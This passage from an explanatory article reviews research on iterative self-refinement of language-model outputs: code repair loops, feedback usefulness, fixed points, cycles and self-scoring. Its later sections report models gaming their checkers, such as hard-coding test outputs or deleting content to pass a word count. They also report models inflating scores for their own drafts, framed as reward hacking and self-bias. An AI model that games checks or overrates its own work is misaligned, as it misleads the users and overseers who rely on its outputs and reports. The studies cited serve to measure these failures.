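Step 3 determines when the loop stops and also protects correct work. If the checker never rejects a correct draft, the error introduction rate is zero, which raised the ceiling from 80% to 100% in the earlier example with a perfect verifier. If the checker accepts a wrong draft, the loop ends with the error still there.

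The message in step 4 can give a yes/no verdict, such as "fail" for the flood summary, or identify the fault, such as "231 words, limit 200". A verdict is enough to decide whether to keep a draft, but identifying the fault also helps the model write the next one.

Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, had two small models look for bugs in C++ programs from programming contests, up to 100 times in a row, with no tests or other checker. In one setup, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started from correct programs and edited one passage at a time. Each round broke 29% of working programs and repaired 6% of broken ones. If those rates stayed constant, accuracy would fall to about 17%. The model did less damage when it rewrote the whole file. When it did so starting from incorrect programs, it repaired programs slightly more often than it broke them.

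Wang-Lin and colleagues also found an internal activity pattern in the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, that tracked whether it treated a program as buggy. When they suppressed this pattern, the model stopped editing, so every correct program stayed correct and no buggy one was fixed. Making a model more cautious is therefore a poor substitute for running tests, which can identify the programs that need revision while leaving correct ones unchanged.

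### Revising identical first drafts

*Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) compares two ways of revising the same first program. One is Self-Refine, where the model critiques its own program. The other is Self-Debug, where the model sees the results of running it. The comparison covers seven models on three sets of Python problems, which makes 21 combinations:

| Method | Improved | Unchanged | Got worse | Largest gain or loss reported |
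|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Debug | 16 | 5 | 0 | +9.57 points |
| Self-Refine | 4 | 1 | 16 | −8.07 points |

Both methods started from the same programs, so luck in the first draft can't explain the difference. Self-Debug rarely broke a working program, while Self-Refine often broke more programs than it fixed. Self-Refine also used more tokens.

This is strong evidence that running the code helps, but the reason is less clear. The results of a run show the model what went wrong, and they also show when a program already works and can be left alone. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects, and it covers only one round.

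*One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, a study from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, describes how the damage under Self-Refine can happen. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, critics reported flaws in correct programs, and the model that wrote the programs introduced real bugs while trying to fix the reported flaws. Using smaller, cheaper models as critics made the problem worse and raised the total cost, because the loop ran for more rounds.

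A second model is an outside source, but its critique can be just as wrong as the first model's own. Tests have the advantage of being reliable about what they test.

### Repairing code from error messages

Arimbur ran the repair loop described in the previous section with seven models on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP (257). The averages below give each model equal weight:

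| Problems solved | First attempt | After 1 repair | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 80.1% | 86.8% | 88.7% | 90.1% | 90.4% |
| MBPP | 66.0% | 81.4% | 85.0% | 87.0% | 87.5% |

Every model improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP. No model could have scored lower, because the loop stopped as soon as a program passed the same tests that determined the score. In ordinary programming, the available tests cover only part of what the user wants, so the gains would probably be smaller.

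Part of the gain also came from fixing format problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 73.2% of HumanEval at first, partly because its reasoning text sometimes interfered with extracting the program from its reply. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 0% to 16% on 50 harder problems from LiveCodeBench, and its initial zero was partly due to the required input and output format.

The chance of a repair fell quickly from round to round. On HumanEval, the models together failed 229 times on the first attempt. They repaired 34% of these failures in the first repair round, then 14%, 12% and 4% of the remaining failures in the next three. A constant 34% repair rate would have left about 43 failures after four rounds, but 110 remained. The models probably repaired the easier faults first, as with the mixed questions in the two-rate model.

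Some models also stop improving. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* reports that the first repair attempt produced 53% of the total gain in the share of tests passed. Among runs that never recovered, 38% to 49% produced the same wrong program for ten attempts. Showing the model its full history of attempts did not help overall, and on competition problems it lowered the recovery rate by 7.5 points. A loop could detect a repeated program with little compute and start afresh.

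Arimbur's models repaired undefined names much more often than failed assertions, where the program runs but gives the wrong result. They repaired syntax errors about 66% of the time, a rate between the other two.

The error message for an undefined name identifies the missing name, which often makes the fix obvious. A failed assertion shows that an error exists but gives little information about what the program computed or why, so the model has to find the faulty logic itself. That search is much of the difficulty of self-correction without outside help. The problems themselves probably affect repair rates too. The repair rate for failed assertions was about 63% on MBPP, where the programs are shorter, against 45% on HumanEval, and logical errors may be more common on problems that are already hard for the model.

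*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) reports a similar pattern with four models and two programming languages. The models often fixed syntax and runtime errors quickly but struggled with logical ones. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini kept improving over several rounds, while the others levelled off early. This makes sense if the remaining errors are ones the feedback doesn't explain.

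A better repair prompt may make up for a poor error message. When Arimbur asked Llama 3.3 70B to work out the cause of the error before fixing it, two repair rounds added 12.2 points, compared with 6.7 for the plain prompt. Some of this difference could be chance, because first-attempt scores differed by up to 3 points between runs even though the first prompt was the same.

### How much does a yes/no verdict achieve?

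In *GraphInstruct*, Wei, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured the value of a verdict separately. They asked models to produce graphs (networks of points joined by lines) that met stated requirements, such as a connected graph with eight points, each joined to exactly three others. A program checked every requirement.

With GPT-4o-mini and a limit of three rounds, feedback that listed the violations in detail raised the quality score by 0.061 on a scale from 0 to 1. A pass-or-fail verdict alone raised it by 0.046, or 75% as much. When the three models tested could retry up to three times without a checker, their scores stayed within 0.01 of those from a single attempt. Extra attempts help little if nothing identifies the good one, so much of the verdict's value probably comes from letting the system keep a graph that passes.

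The gains from allowing more rounds also leveled off at about five. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.800 with a limit of one round, 0.810 with three and 0.821 with five. With limits between 7 and 20, it scored between 0.816 and 0.827, with no clear trend.

On hard mathematics, detailed feedback helped much more than only saying that the answer was wrong. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question. After a wrong answer, the model received either a statement that it was wrong or an explanation from GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. A filter removed the final answer from the explanation. On AIME 2024, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% with explanations, 26.7 points (8 of the 30 problems) more than with the statement alone.

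An AIME answer is a single number, so a right-or-wrong verdict gives the model almost no information about which step failed. A second guess is also unlikely to be right by luck. But a feedback model that has read the solution may describe the next step as well as locate the fault, and its explanation is then partly a hint. The 26.7 points therefore overestimate what an ordinary checker could add by locating faults.

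### When good feedback doesn't help

Even with these explanations, the models levelled off, usually after two to four rounds of fast improvement. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues estimated the accuracy each model would have reached if it had used all the sound feedback it received. Even the best models ended 15 to 25% below that level on AIME and 3 to 8% below it on the science questions in GPQA.

They then used o4-mini to sort the questions that two versions of Claude 3.7 had still not solved after ten attempts. In 62.8% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset and model, the feedback was clear and accurate but the model had failed to use it. The share was 100% for both versions on AIME, but that can involve only a handful of problems. Human annotators agreed with 96% of o4-mini's labels in a sample.

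Jiang, Zhang and colleagues call this "feedback resistance", and some of it looks like stubbornness. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to one or two options that the feedback had already rejected. GPQA has four options per question, so a model that tried a new one each time would always be right by the fourth attempt. Llama-4-Maverick reached only 96.5% accuracy after ten attempts, even with explanations.

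In other cases the model may be unable to do what the feedback describes. One task was to multiply ordinary-looking numbers by the rules of base 16, and no model exceeded 20% after ten attempts. The researchers found no link between these failures and either the model's confidence in its first answer or its likely familiarity with the subject. Different models also got stuck on different questions. Generating 25 answers and discarding those already rejected helped, but the models still fell short of the estimated level.

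The best current models probably have less trouble with this. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never failed in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, where a program listed every violation. But removing ten words is easier than repairing a proof, so that result may not hold for hard reasoning.

People are another outside source, and they can supply information that checking would not reveal. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports how often a revised answer resolved the issue that a user had raised. On naturalistic examples, a large model's revisions resolved the issue in 70% of cases without the feedback and 89% with it. A small model's rate rose from 26% to 53%, so it still failed almost half the time with the feedback. The measure favours revisions made with the feedback, because the feedback identifies the issue being evaluated. Even so, the large model's 70% suggests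 that it could find many of the problems by itself.

### What the checker doesn't measure

GraphInstruct also includes tasks that ask for graphs from a particular field, such as a social network, a citation network or a molecule. Feedback made almost no difference on these tasks. Wei and colleagues tried 24 combinations of round limit and feedback detail, and the score stayed between 0.750 and 0.754.

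One of these tasks asks for a social network of ten users in an online community. The program checks the number of users, how densely they are connected and whether the network is in one piece. The models mostly met such requirements already, so the program found few problems. They lost points on how closely the graph's text, including its labels, matched a reference graph, and the program didn't measure that.

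Three worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's score on this class from 0.744 to 0.798, and a system that also added facts about each field reached 0.843. Both gave the model information about the target that the checker could not provide. Wei and colleagues conclude that such tasks need retrieved domain knowledge more than further rounds. They may be right, but the score partly rewards overlap with one reference text, so a sensible network with different labels would lose points. The flat scores are therefore better evidence about the checker's limits than about the models' knowledge of social networks.

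In *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (Guo and Bereyhi, 2026), by contrast, the checker tested exactly what the models got wrong. The main task was to divide a fixed power budget among radio channels to maximize the total data rate. An answer was valid if it was a list of the right length that stayed within the budget. After an invalid answer, the model received a message that described the fault, for example by giving the total power and the limit. After a valid but suboptimal answer, it received the data rate and a suggestion to rebalance the powers.

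With one attempt, o4-mini gave valid answers to about half of the problems with 90 channels. With up to five attempts, its share of valid answers stayed above half for problems with up to 130 channels. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's share stayed above half for up to 170 channels with one attempt, and was above 90% at 200 channels with up to five. The share of valid answers that were optimal also rose.

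It's unclear how much of this came from the feedback, because the researchers recorded the best valid answer from all five attempts and didn't compare it with the best of five independent attempts. Gemini's single attempts were valid more than a third of the time at 200 channels. If each attempt had a 40% chance of being valid on every problem, five independent attempts would produce at least one valid answer 92% of the time, about what the feedback loop achieved.

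Many failures were near misses. In one example with 150 channels and a budget of 60, o4-mini's powers followed the optimal pattern but added up to 60.45. With more channels, the models more often returned lists of the wrong length. Feedback reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. An ordinary algorithm solves the same problem in milliseconds, and Guo and Bereyhi used its answer to decide when to stop the experiment. They therefore recommend that models propose solutions and leave the exact arithmetic to conventional software.

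A model can also pass a check with a bad output. It could bring the flood summary under 200 words by deleting the repair cost, and a word counter would accept the result. A program could pass the known tests by hard-coding their expected outputs and fail on everything else. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, that systems can exploit or overfit their validators.

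The survey also uses a recursion much like that of Xu and colleagues. In the survey's account, validation can reduce the new error, and returning to an earlier state can limit the damage from a bad series of steps. Neither guarantees the lower propagation factor that Xu and colleagues assume. A system with a checker can also reject a worse draft and keep the old one, which their theorem doesn't consider. The measured error then can't rise, as with keeping the highest-scoring draft in *Self-Refine*, but errors that the checker doesn't measure can still grow.

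### A long run that ended in a checked proof

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the agents proved that their solutions can "blow up", meaning the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 agents took part and that Lean has checked the result.

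The software developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's figures for the run. The agents took about 88 hours to reach their solution, sending 2.7 million messages and producing about 130 billion tokens of output on this problem. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours putting the proof into Lean and verifying it.

This shows that a very long generation process can end in a correct result. The agents must have made many mistakes, but none invalidated the final proof. As Scientific American notes, certification in Lean all but guarantees that a proof is correct. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, because Lean only checks that the proof establishes the formal statement.

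The run doesn't show how much the refinement rounds contributed. OpenAI's figures include no comparison run without critiques or revisions, and with 10,000 agents, much of the success could have come from trying many approaches and keeping the best. The 17 hours of formalisation came after the agents had found their solution, so the figures don't show whether, or how much, a proof checker guided the search. The agents sent another 2.2 million messages on other problems, so the successful run was one of several attempts at hard questions.

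There is also a dispute about whether the agents had outside help. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI began working on the proof after learning of a method that he and Levent Alpöge had been using on a related problem. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, part of the success may have come from knowing about that method.

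## Is an output that stops changing close to the target?

An output that stops changing can be close to the target or far from it. Stability shows only that the model has stopped revising the text, though it is natural to treat such a draft as finished when no test or checker is available. In different experiments, repeated revision has ended in polished abstracts, broken programs and a mistranslation that the model scored as perfect.

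A simple test is to give the model an ideal answer to a similar task, if one is available, and see how much one revision changes the answer.

### When every draft ends in the same place

A revision is a *contraction* if it brings any two texts closer together by at least a fixed factor ρ (rho), where ρ is below 1. Let R(x) be the text that one revision makes from x, and let d be the distance between two texts. Then, for any texts x and z:

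d(R(x), R(z)) ≤ ρ × d(x, z)

With ρ = 0.4, two drafts that start 0.50 apart are at most 0.20 apart after one revision and 0.08 after two. By the Banach fixed-point theorem, repeated revision then makes every draft converge to the same fixed point. *Self-conditioned Flow Map Language Models via Fixed-point Flows* (2026) uses this theorem to analyse models that repeatedly refine an internal estimate of a text.

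Nothing in the definition mentions the target. A model that replaced every draft with the same soup recipe would be a perfect contraction, with ρ = 0. To find how far the fixed point x* is from a target y, compare both with R(y), the text that one revision makes from the target:

d(x*, y) ≤ d(x*, R(y)) + d(R(y), y)

Revision leaves x* unchanged, so the first term on the right is the distance between two revised texts, which is at most ρ × d(x*, y). Rearranging gives

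d(x*, y) ≤ d(R(y), y) / (1 − ρ)

If ρ is 0.4 and one revision moves the ideal answer by 0.06, the fixed point is at least 0.06/1.4 ≈ 0.043 and at most 0.06/0.6 = 0.10 away from the ideal. A model that changes the ideal answer at all therefore can't settle on it.

The same reasoning gives the recursion behind the error-propagation theorem. A revised draft's distance from the target is at most d(R(y), y) plus ρ times the old draft's distance. The first term is the fresh error, now defined so that someone with an ideal answer can measure it, and ρ is the propagation factor. The drift equilibria and the accuracy ceiling in earlier sections are also fixed points of such recursions.

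However, a model that preserves facts can't be a contraction on all texts. Suppose two drafts of the flood summary differ by one character, with the repair cost given as 3 million in one and 8 million in the other. With ρ = 0.4, a single revision would have to make them identical, because edits come in whole characters. Without the original report, the model has no basis for choosing between the figures, and a careful model will leave both unchanged. Each draft then has its own fixed point, and the wrong cost remains in every later round. Contraction is more plausible for style, where the model can revise different wordings towards the same one.

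### Fifty abstracts, ten revisions

Wu and colleagues provide the best evidence that a text stabilizes when a fairly recent model revises it repeatedly. In each round, they gave GPT-5.5 the title and latest version of a published abstract and told it to improve the writing while preserving all the content. They measured each edit as the number of single-character changes divided by the length of the longer version.

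At the default temperature, the average edit closely followed an exponential curve:

Δₜ ≈ 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

Here t is 0 for the first revision. The curve gives edits of 6.6%, 3.0% and 1.6% in the first three rounds, then flattens at 0.7%. It fits very well (R² = 0.990), but a curve with three free parameters would fit almost any smooth decline over ten rounds.

| | Default temperature | Temperature 0 |
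|---|---|---|
| Abstracts with at least one unchanged round | 94% | 100% |
| Average time to reach it, in rounds | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Average edit in the last round | 0.55% | 0.03% |
| Abstracts unchanged in the last round | 56% | 92% |

At temperature 0, every abstract had reached what Wu and colleagues call an exact fixed point, but 8% changed again in the last round. Text that stays the same for one round can therefore still change later, probably because temperature 0 doesn't remove all the randomness.

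Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared the original, the first revision and the tenth version of ten abstracts from the temperature 0 runs. It preferred the tenth version every time. On a scale from 1 to 5, average clarity rose from 4.0 to 5.0 and conciseness from 3.9 to 5.0. This suggests that the abstracts settled on good versions, but ten is a small sample. The judge also gave all ten final versions full marks for clarity, conciseness, style and technical fidelity, so it may have been lenient.

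The target was also easy, because the abstracts came from ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and so had already been carefully edited. The prompt told GPT-5.5 to leave good sentences unchanged and avoid needless paraphrasing, which favours small edits. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the outputs of such loops can settle or keep changing, depending on the prompt.

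The experiment didn't test whether revision corrects factual errors. GPT-5.5 had no access to the papers themselves, and the prompt required it to preserve every number. If an abstract had contained a wrong figure, a model following the prompt would have kept it.

### The noise floor

Random word choice can keep changing a draft even after it has stopped getting closer to a fixed point. In *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics*, Wu, Yu and Yin (2026) assume that each round multiplies the expected distance from a preferred text x* by ρ and adds at most σ of noise. This is the recursion from the error-propagation theorem with noise in place of fresh error, so the bound on the distance levels off at σ/(1 − ρ), the noise floor. Near the floor, further rounds mostly reshuffle the wording. The bound on the size of each edit levels off at twice the noise floor, because consecutive drafts can lie on opposite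 sides of x*.

Wu, Yu and Yin apply this to the curve from the abstracts and get ρ ≈ 0.397 and σ ≈ 0.0021. Both estimates treat an upper bound as exact, so the true values could be higher. A higher ρ would weaken the distance bound. If ρ were 0.8 instead of 0.4, a revision that moves the ideal answer by 0.06 would guarantee only that the fixed point is within 0.30 of it.

They also acknowledge that one trajectory doesn't establish contraction, because it shows how much a text changes from round to round but not whether different drafts approach each other. Suppose a model removes 60% of the remaining stylistic faults in each round and never changes the facts. Each round's edits are 0.4 times the size of the previous round's, as in a contraction, but two drafts that state different repair costs never become the same. A direct test would start from several drafts of the same document and measure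 whether the distances between them shrink.

A smaller technical problem is that the proofs assume a detour is never shorter than the direct route, but the edit measure used for the abstracts can break this rule. Going from "ab" to "ba" is a distance of 1, but going through "aba" takes two steps of one third each. The effect is small for texts of similar length.

In the same paper's code experiment, the revision loops settled on incorrect programs. The model worked on two real bugs from Python libraries, with five runs per bug, and revised its own code for ten rounds without seeing the hidden tests. The runs settled on programs that passed 14.3% of the tests for one bug and 40.0% for the other. Neither further revision without feedback nor generic feedback changed these rates, although generic feedback could make the model rewrite a lot of code. For the second bug, explaining the root cause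 led to a program that passed every test in all five runs.

Wu, Yu and Yin chose these bugs partly because the model got stuck on them, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* is better evidence on that point, since about half or more of its failed runs ended with three identical drafts in a row.

### Drafts that alternate

Some loops keep alternating between versions instead of settling on one. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase each of 1,000 English sentences 15 times in a row. Each new version tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. In a sentence about the US Senate, GPT-4o-mini alternated between a "safeguard" that stops a majority from "dominating" the minority and a "protection" that stops it from "overpowering" the minority.

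An exact cycle of this kind would show that revision is not a contraction. If one revision turns text A into B and the next turns B back into A, revision leaves the distance between them unchanged, whereas a contraction would shrink it. The cycles in this experiment were only approximate, so they are strong evidence against a contraction but don't strictly disprove it.

The task encouraged alternation, because a paraphrase has to differ from the text before it. The researchers also kept the most probable of ten candidates in each round, and choosing one at random instead weakened the pattern. Still, the pattern persisted when they changed the prompt or the model, or raised the temperature. When each new version had to differ from the last two, the model cycled among three versions instead.

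Wang and colleagues report similar cycles for polishing, which is closer to self-refinement. Their score, 0.86 for polishing, measures how similar each version is to the one two rounds earlier. A text that never changed would score 1, so distinguishing a cycle from a fixed point also requires their round-by-round comparisons. GPT-5.5's abstracts probably settled more completely because the prompt allowed the model to leave sentences unchanged.

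Cycles also appeared in the newer bug-fixing experiment by Wang-Lin and colleagues, though only with small models. They were more common when the model edited one passage at a time than when it rewrote the whole file. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite removed "+ 1" from a formula and put it back in the next round, explaining each time why the other version was a bug. Some cycles alternated between a correct program and an incorrect one, so whether the user ends up with working code depends on whether the loop stops after an odd or an even number of rounds.

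### Where retellings end up

A property such as length or tone can settle even while the wording keeps changing. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 model calls, with five chains per text. They tested six models on three tasks: rephrasing the text, taking inspiration from it and continuing it.

For each property, they fitted a straight line that predicts its value at the end of a chain from its value at the start:

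final value = I + s × initial value

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to I/(1 − s). They call this value the position of the *attractor* and 1 − s its strength. Suppose a summary's final length is 90 words plus 0.4 times its initial length. The attractor is then at 150 words, which suits the flood summary. If the 90 were 180, the attractor would be at 300 words, well over the limit.

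In the experiment, toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to almost zero, which is where most users would want it. Final length was less reliable because it depended partly on the model, whatever the writer wanted. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B tended to shorten the texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B tended to lengthen them.

Looser tasks had stronger attractors, with rephrasing the weakest of the three and continuation the strongest. This fits the advice to give specific instructions, since a vague request lets the model move further towards its default tendencies. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may settle at different values, but the method would also work for them.

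### Rising scores, unchanged quality

A model's own scores are a poor guide to whether text that has stopped changing is close to the target. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models translate, criticise and revise texts over ten rounds. The main test used four languages with relatively little training data, including Yoruba and Igbo. The loop accepted a new translation only if the model scored it higher than the old one.

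GPT-4 and Gemini gave their translations higher and higher scores, while an automatic comparison with reference translations showed no improvement. In one example, a Yoruba speaker describes four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4's translations had four rats that developed diabetes. Scores run from −25 to 0, where 0 means no errors:

| Version | Human score | GPT-4's own score |
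|---|---|---|
| First translation | −11 | −11 |
| First revision | −12 | −10 |
| Second revision | −11 | 0 |

The second revision still had four rats developing diabetes. A loop that stopped at a perfect score would have ended there.

For each model, one graduate student also scored 50 Yoruba translations from before the first revision and after the tenth. The gap between the model's score and the student's grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4 and from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini. Xu, Zhu and colleagues call this gap *self-bias*.

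Part of the growth may come from keeping the highest score. If a model wrote eleven translations of equal quality and scored them with random errors, the highest score would be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average. The recorded score would therefore rise even if the model didn't favour its own work. This can't explain the gap before the first revision, but it shows a weakness in keeping the highest-scoring draft, which Madaan and colleagues recommend for *Self-Refine*.

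In a second experiment, the loop always continued from the latest draft, so selection can't explain the rise. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 edit 23 college application essays over five rounds. The same model was both author and judge. Three people scored each version, and nobody scored more than one version from the same run of edits.

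With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose while the human scores stalled and then fell in the last round. Only grammar and punctuation kept improving in both sets of scores. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but the human scores also rose in later rounds. Current models may therefore inflate their scores less, though no repeat of either experiment with them seems to be available.

Pan and colleagues also found a possible remedy, which is to have the model judge an essay without seeing the earlier drafts and comments. GPT-3.5's scores then stayed close to the human ones. Scores were clearly inflated when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but the inflation was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. With only 23 essays, the study could have missed a smaller effect, but scoring drafts in a new session is an easy precaution.

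*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) shows a similar problem in loops that use an outside check. The loops translate ordinary language into formal statements for a prover, a program that checks logical reasoning. The prover's result for the kept version can never get worse, but that version can still lose the original meaning. On e-SNLI, a set of everyday sentences, the third step made some correct versions wrong and fixed none, so the share with the right meaning fell from 64.0% to 63.0%. By the second step, the loop was already repeating many of its earlier candidates.

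Refinement still helped overall. In a hand-checked sample of e-SNLI translations, it fixed 16% and broke 8%, raising the share that were correct from 44% to 52%. On two sets of mathematical problems, the correct share rose by 8 and 16 points, and refinement broke none of the correct ones.

### Are wrong answers easier to dislodge?

If wrong answers were less stable than right ones, a user could test an answer by disturbing the model slightly. In *False Fixed Points*, Okutomi (2025) looked for this difference in yes-or-no factual questions. He uses "false fixed point" to mean an answer that is stable, coherent and confidently wrong. He added small random changes to the numerical input of three open models and measured how far their internal activity moved.

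Questions with confident wrong answers produced only 0.4% to 6.1% more movement than questions with confident right ones. The difference was reliably within 10% in either direction for two of the models, and the result for the third was inconclusive. So this kind of stability is a poor guide to whether an answer is true.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about revision, because it measured internal activity and had no repeated rounds. The labels for right and wrong answers also appear to come from GPT-4.1 mini, while the disturbances were applied to the three other models. If so, the test compares questions that GPT-4.1 mini got right with questions it got wrong, and may not show how stable each model's own errors are.

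### What a small edit can tell a user

Wu and colleagues propose stopping when a revision changes less than 2% of the text and alters the word count by less than 3%, twice in a row. Their abstracts first met this standard after an average of 2.4 revisions at the default temperature and 1.4 at temperature 0. The rule saves time and computation because small edits are a good sign that further revisions by the same model with the same prompt will change little.

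Small changes between rounds don't show that the remaining text is correct. In a summary of 1,000 characters, 2% is 20 characters, enough to change the repair cost or add the word "not". An edit that fixes or introduces a serious error can therefore count as no change. A draft that is wrong in every round, like the stuck programs, also passes the test.

A text may stop changing even though the model has found something to fix. In the bug-fixing experiment, some loops ended because the model reported a bug and then replaced the faulty lines with identical ones. Others ended because its edit targeted lines that weren't in the file. A system should record these failed edits separately from reports that no bugs remain.

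Large edits are just as hard to interpret. A loop can keep returning to earlier drafts even when each draft differs a lot from the one before, so the rule has to compare each new draft with all the earlier ones. Even then, the rule would miss endless rewording. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models repeatedly revise their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. GPT-4o stopped on its own in only one of nine runs, and another run was still going after 101 rounds. About 30% of the distinct words in its prompts were new each time, but many changes only swapped one adjective for another, such as "Adaptive" for "Dynamic".

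Two Claude models, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, stopped on their own in all 18 of their runs, usually within a few rounds. They also tested each version much more and rejected about 70% of their drafts, compared with 4% for GPT-4o. This checking seems a better reason to stop than a small edit. But the task had no outside standard of quality, so Stroganov's results can't show whether the models stopped at the right point.

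For the flood summary, a user could learn more from two quick checks than from watching the edits shrink. They could give the model a summary they consider excellent and see what it changes. They could also put a wrong repair cost in a draft, supply the original report, and see whether the error remains when the text stops changing.
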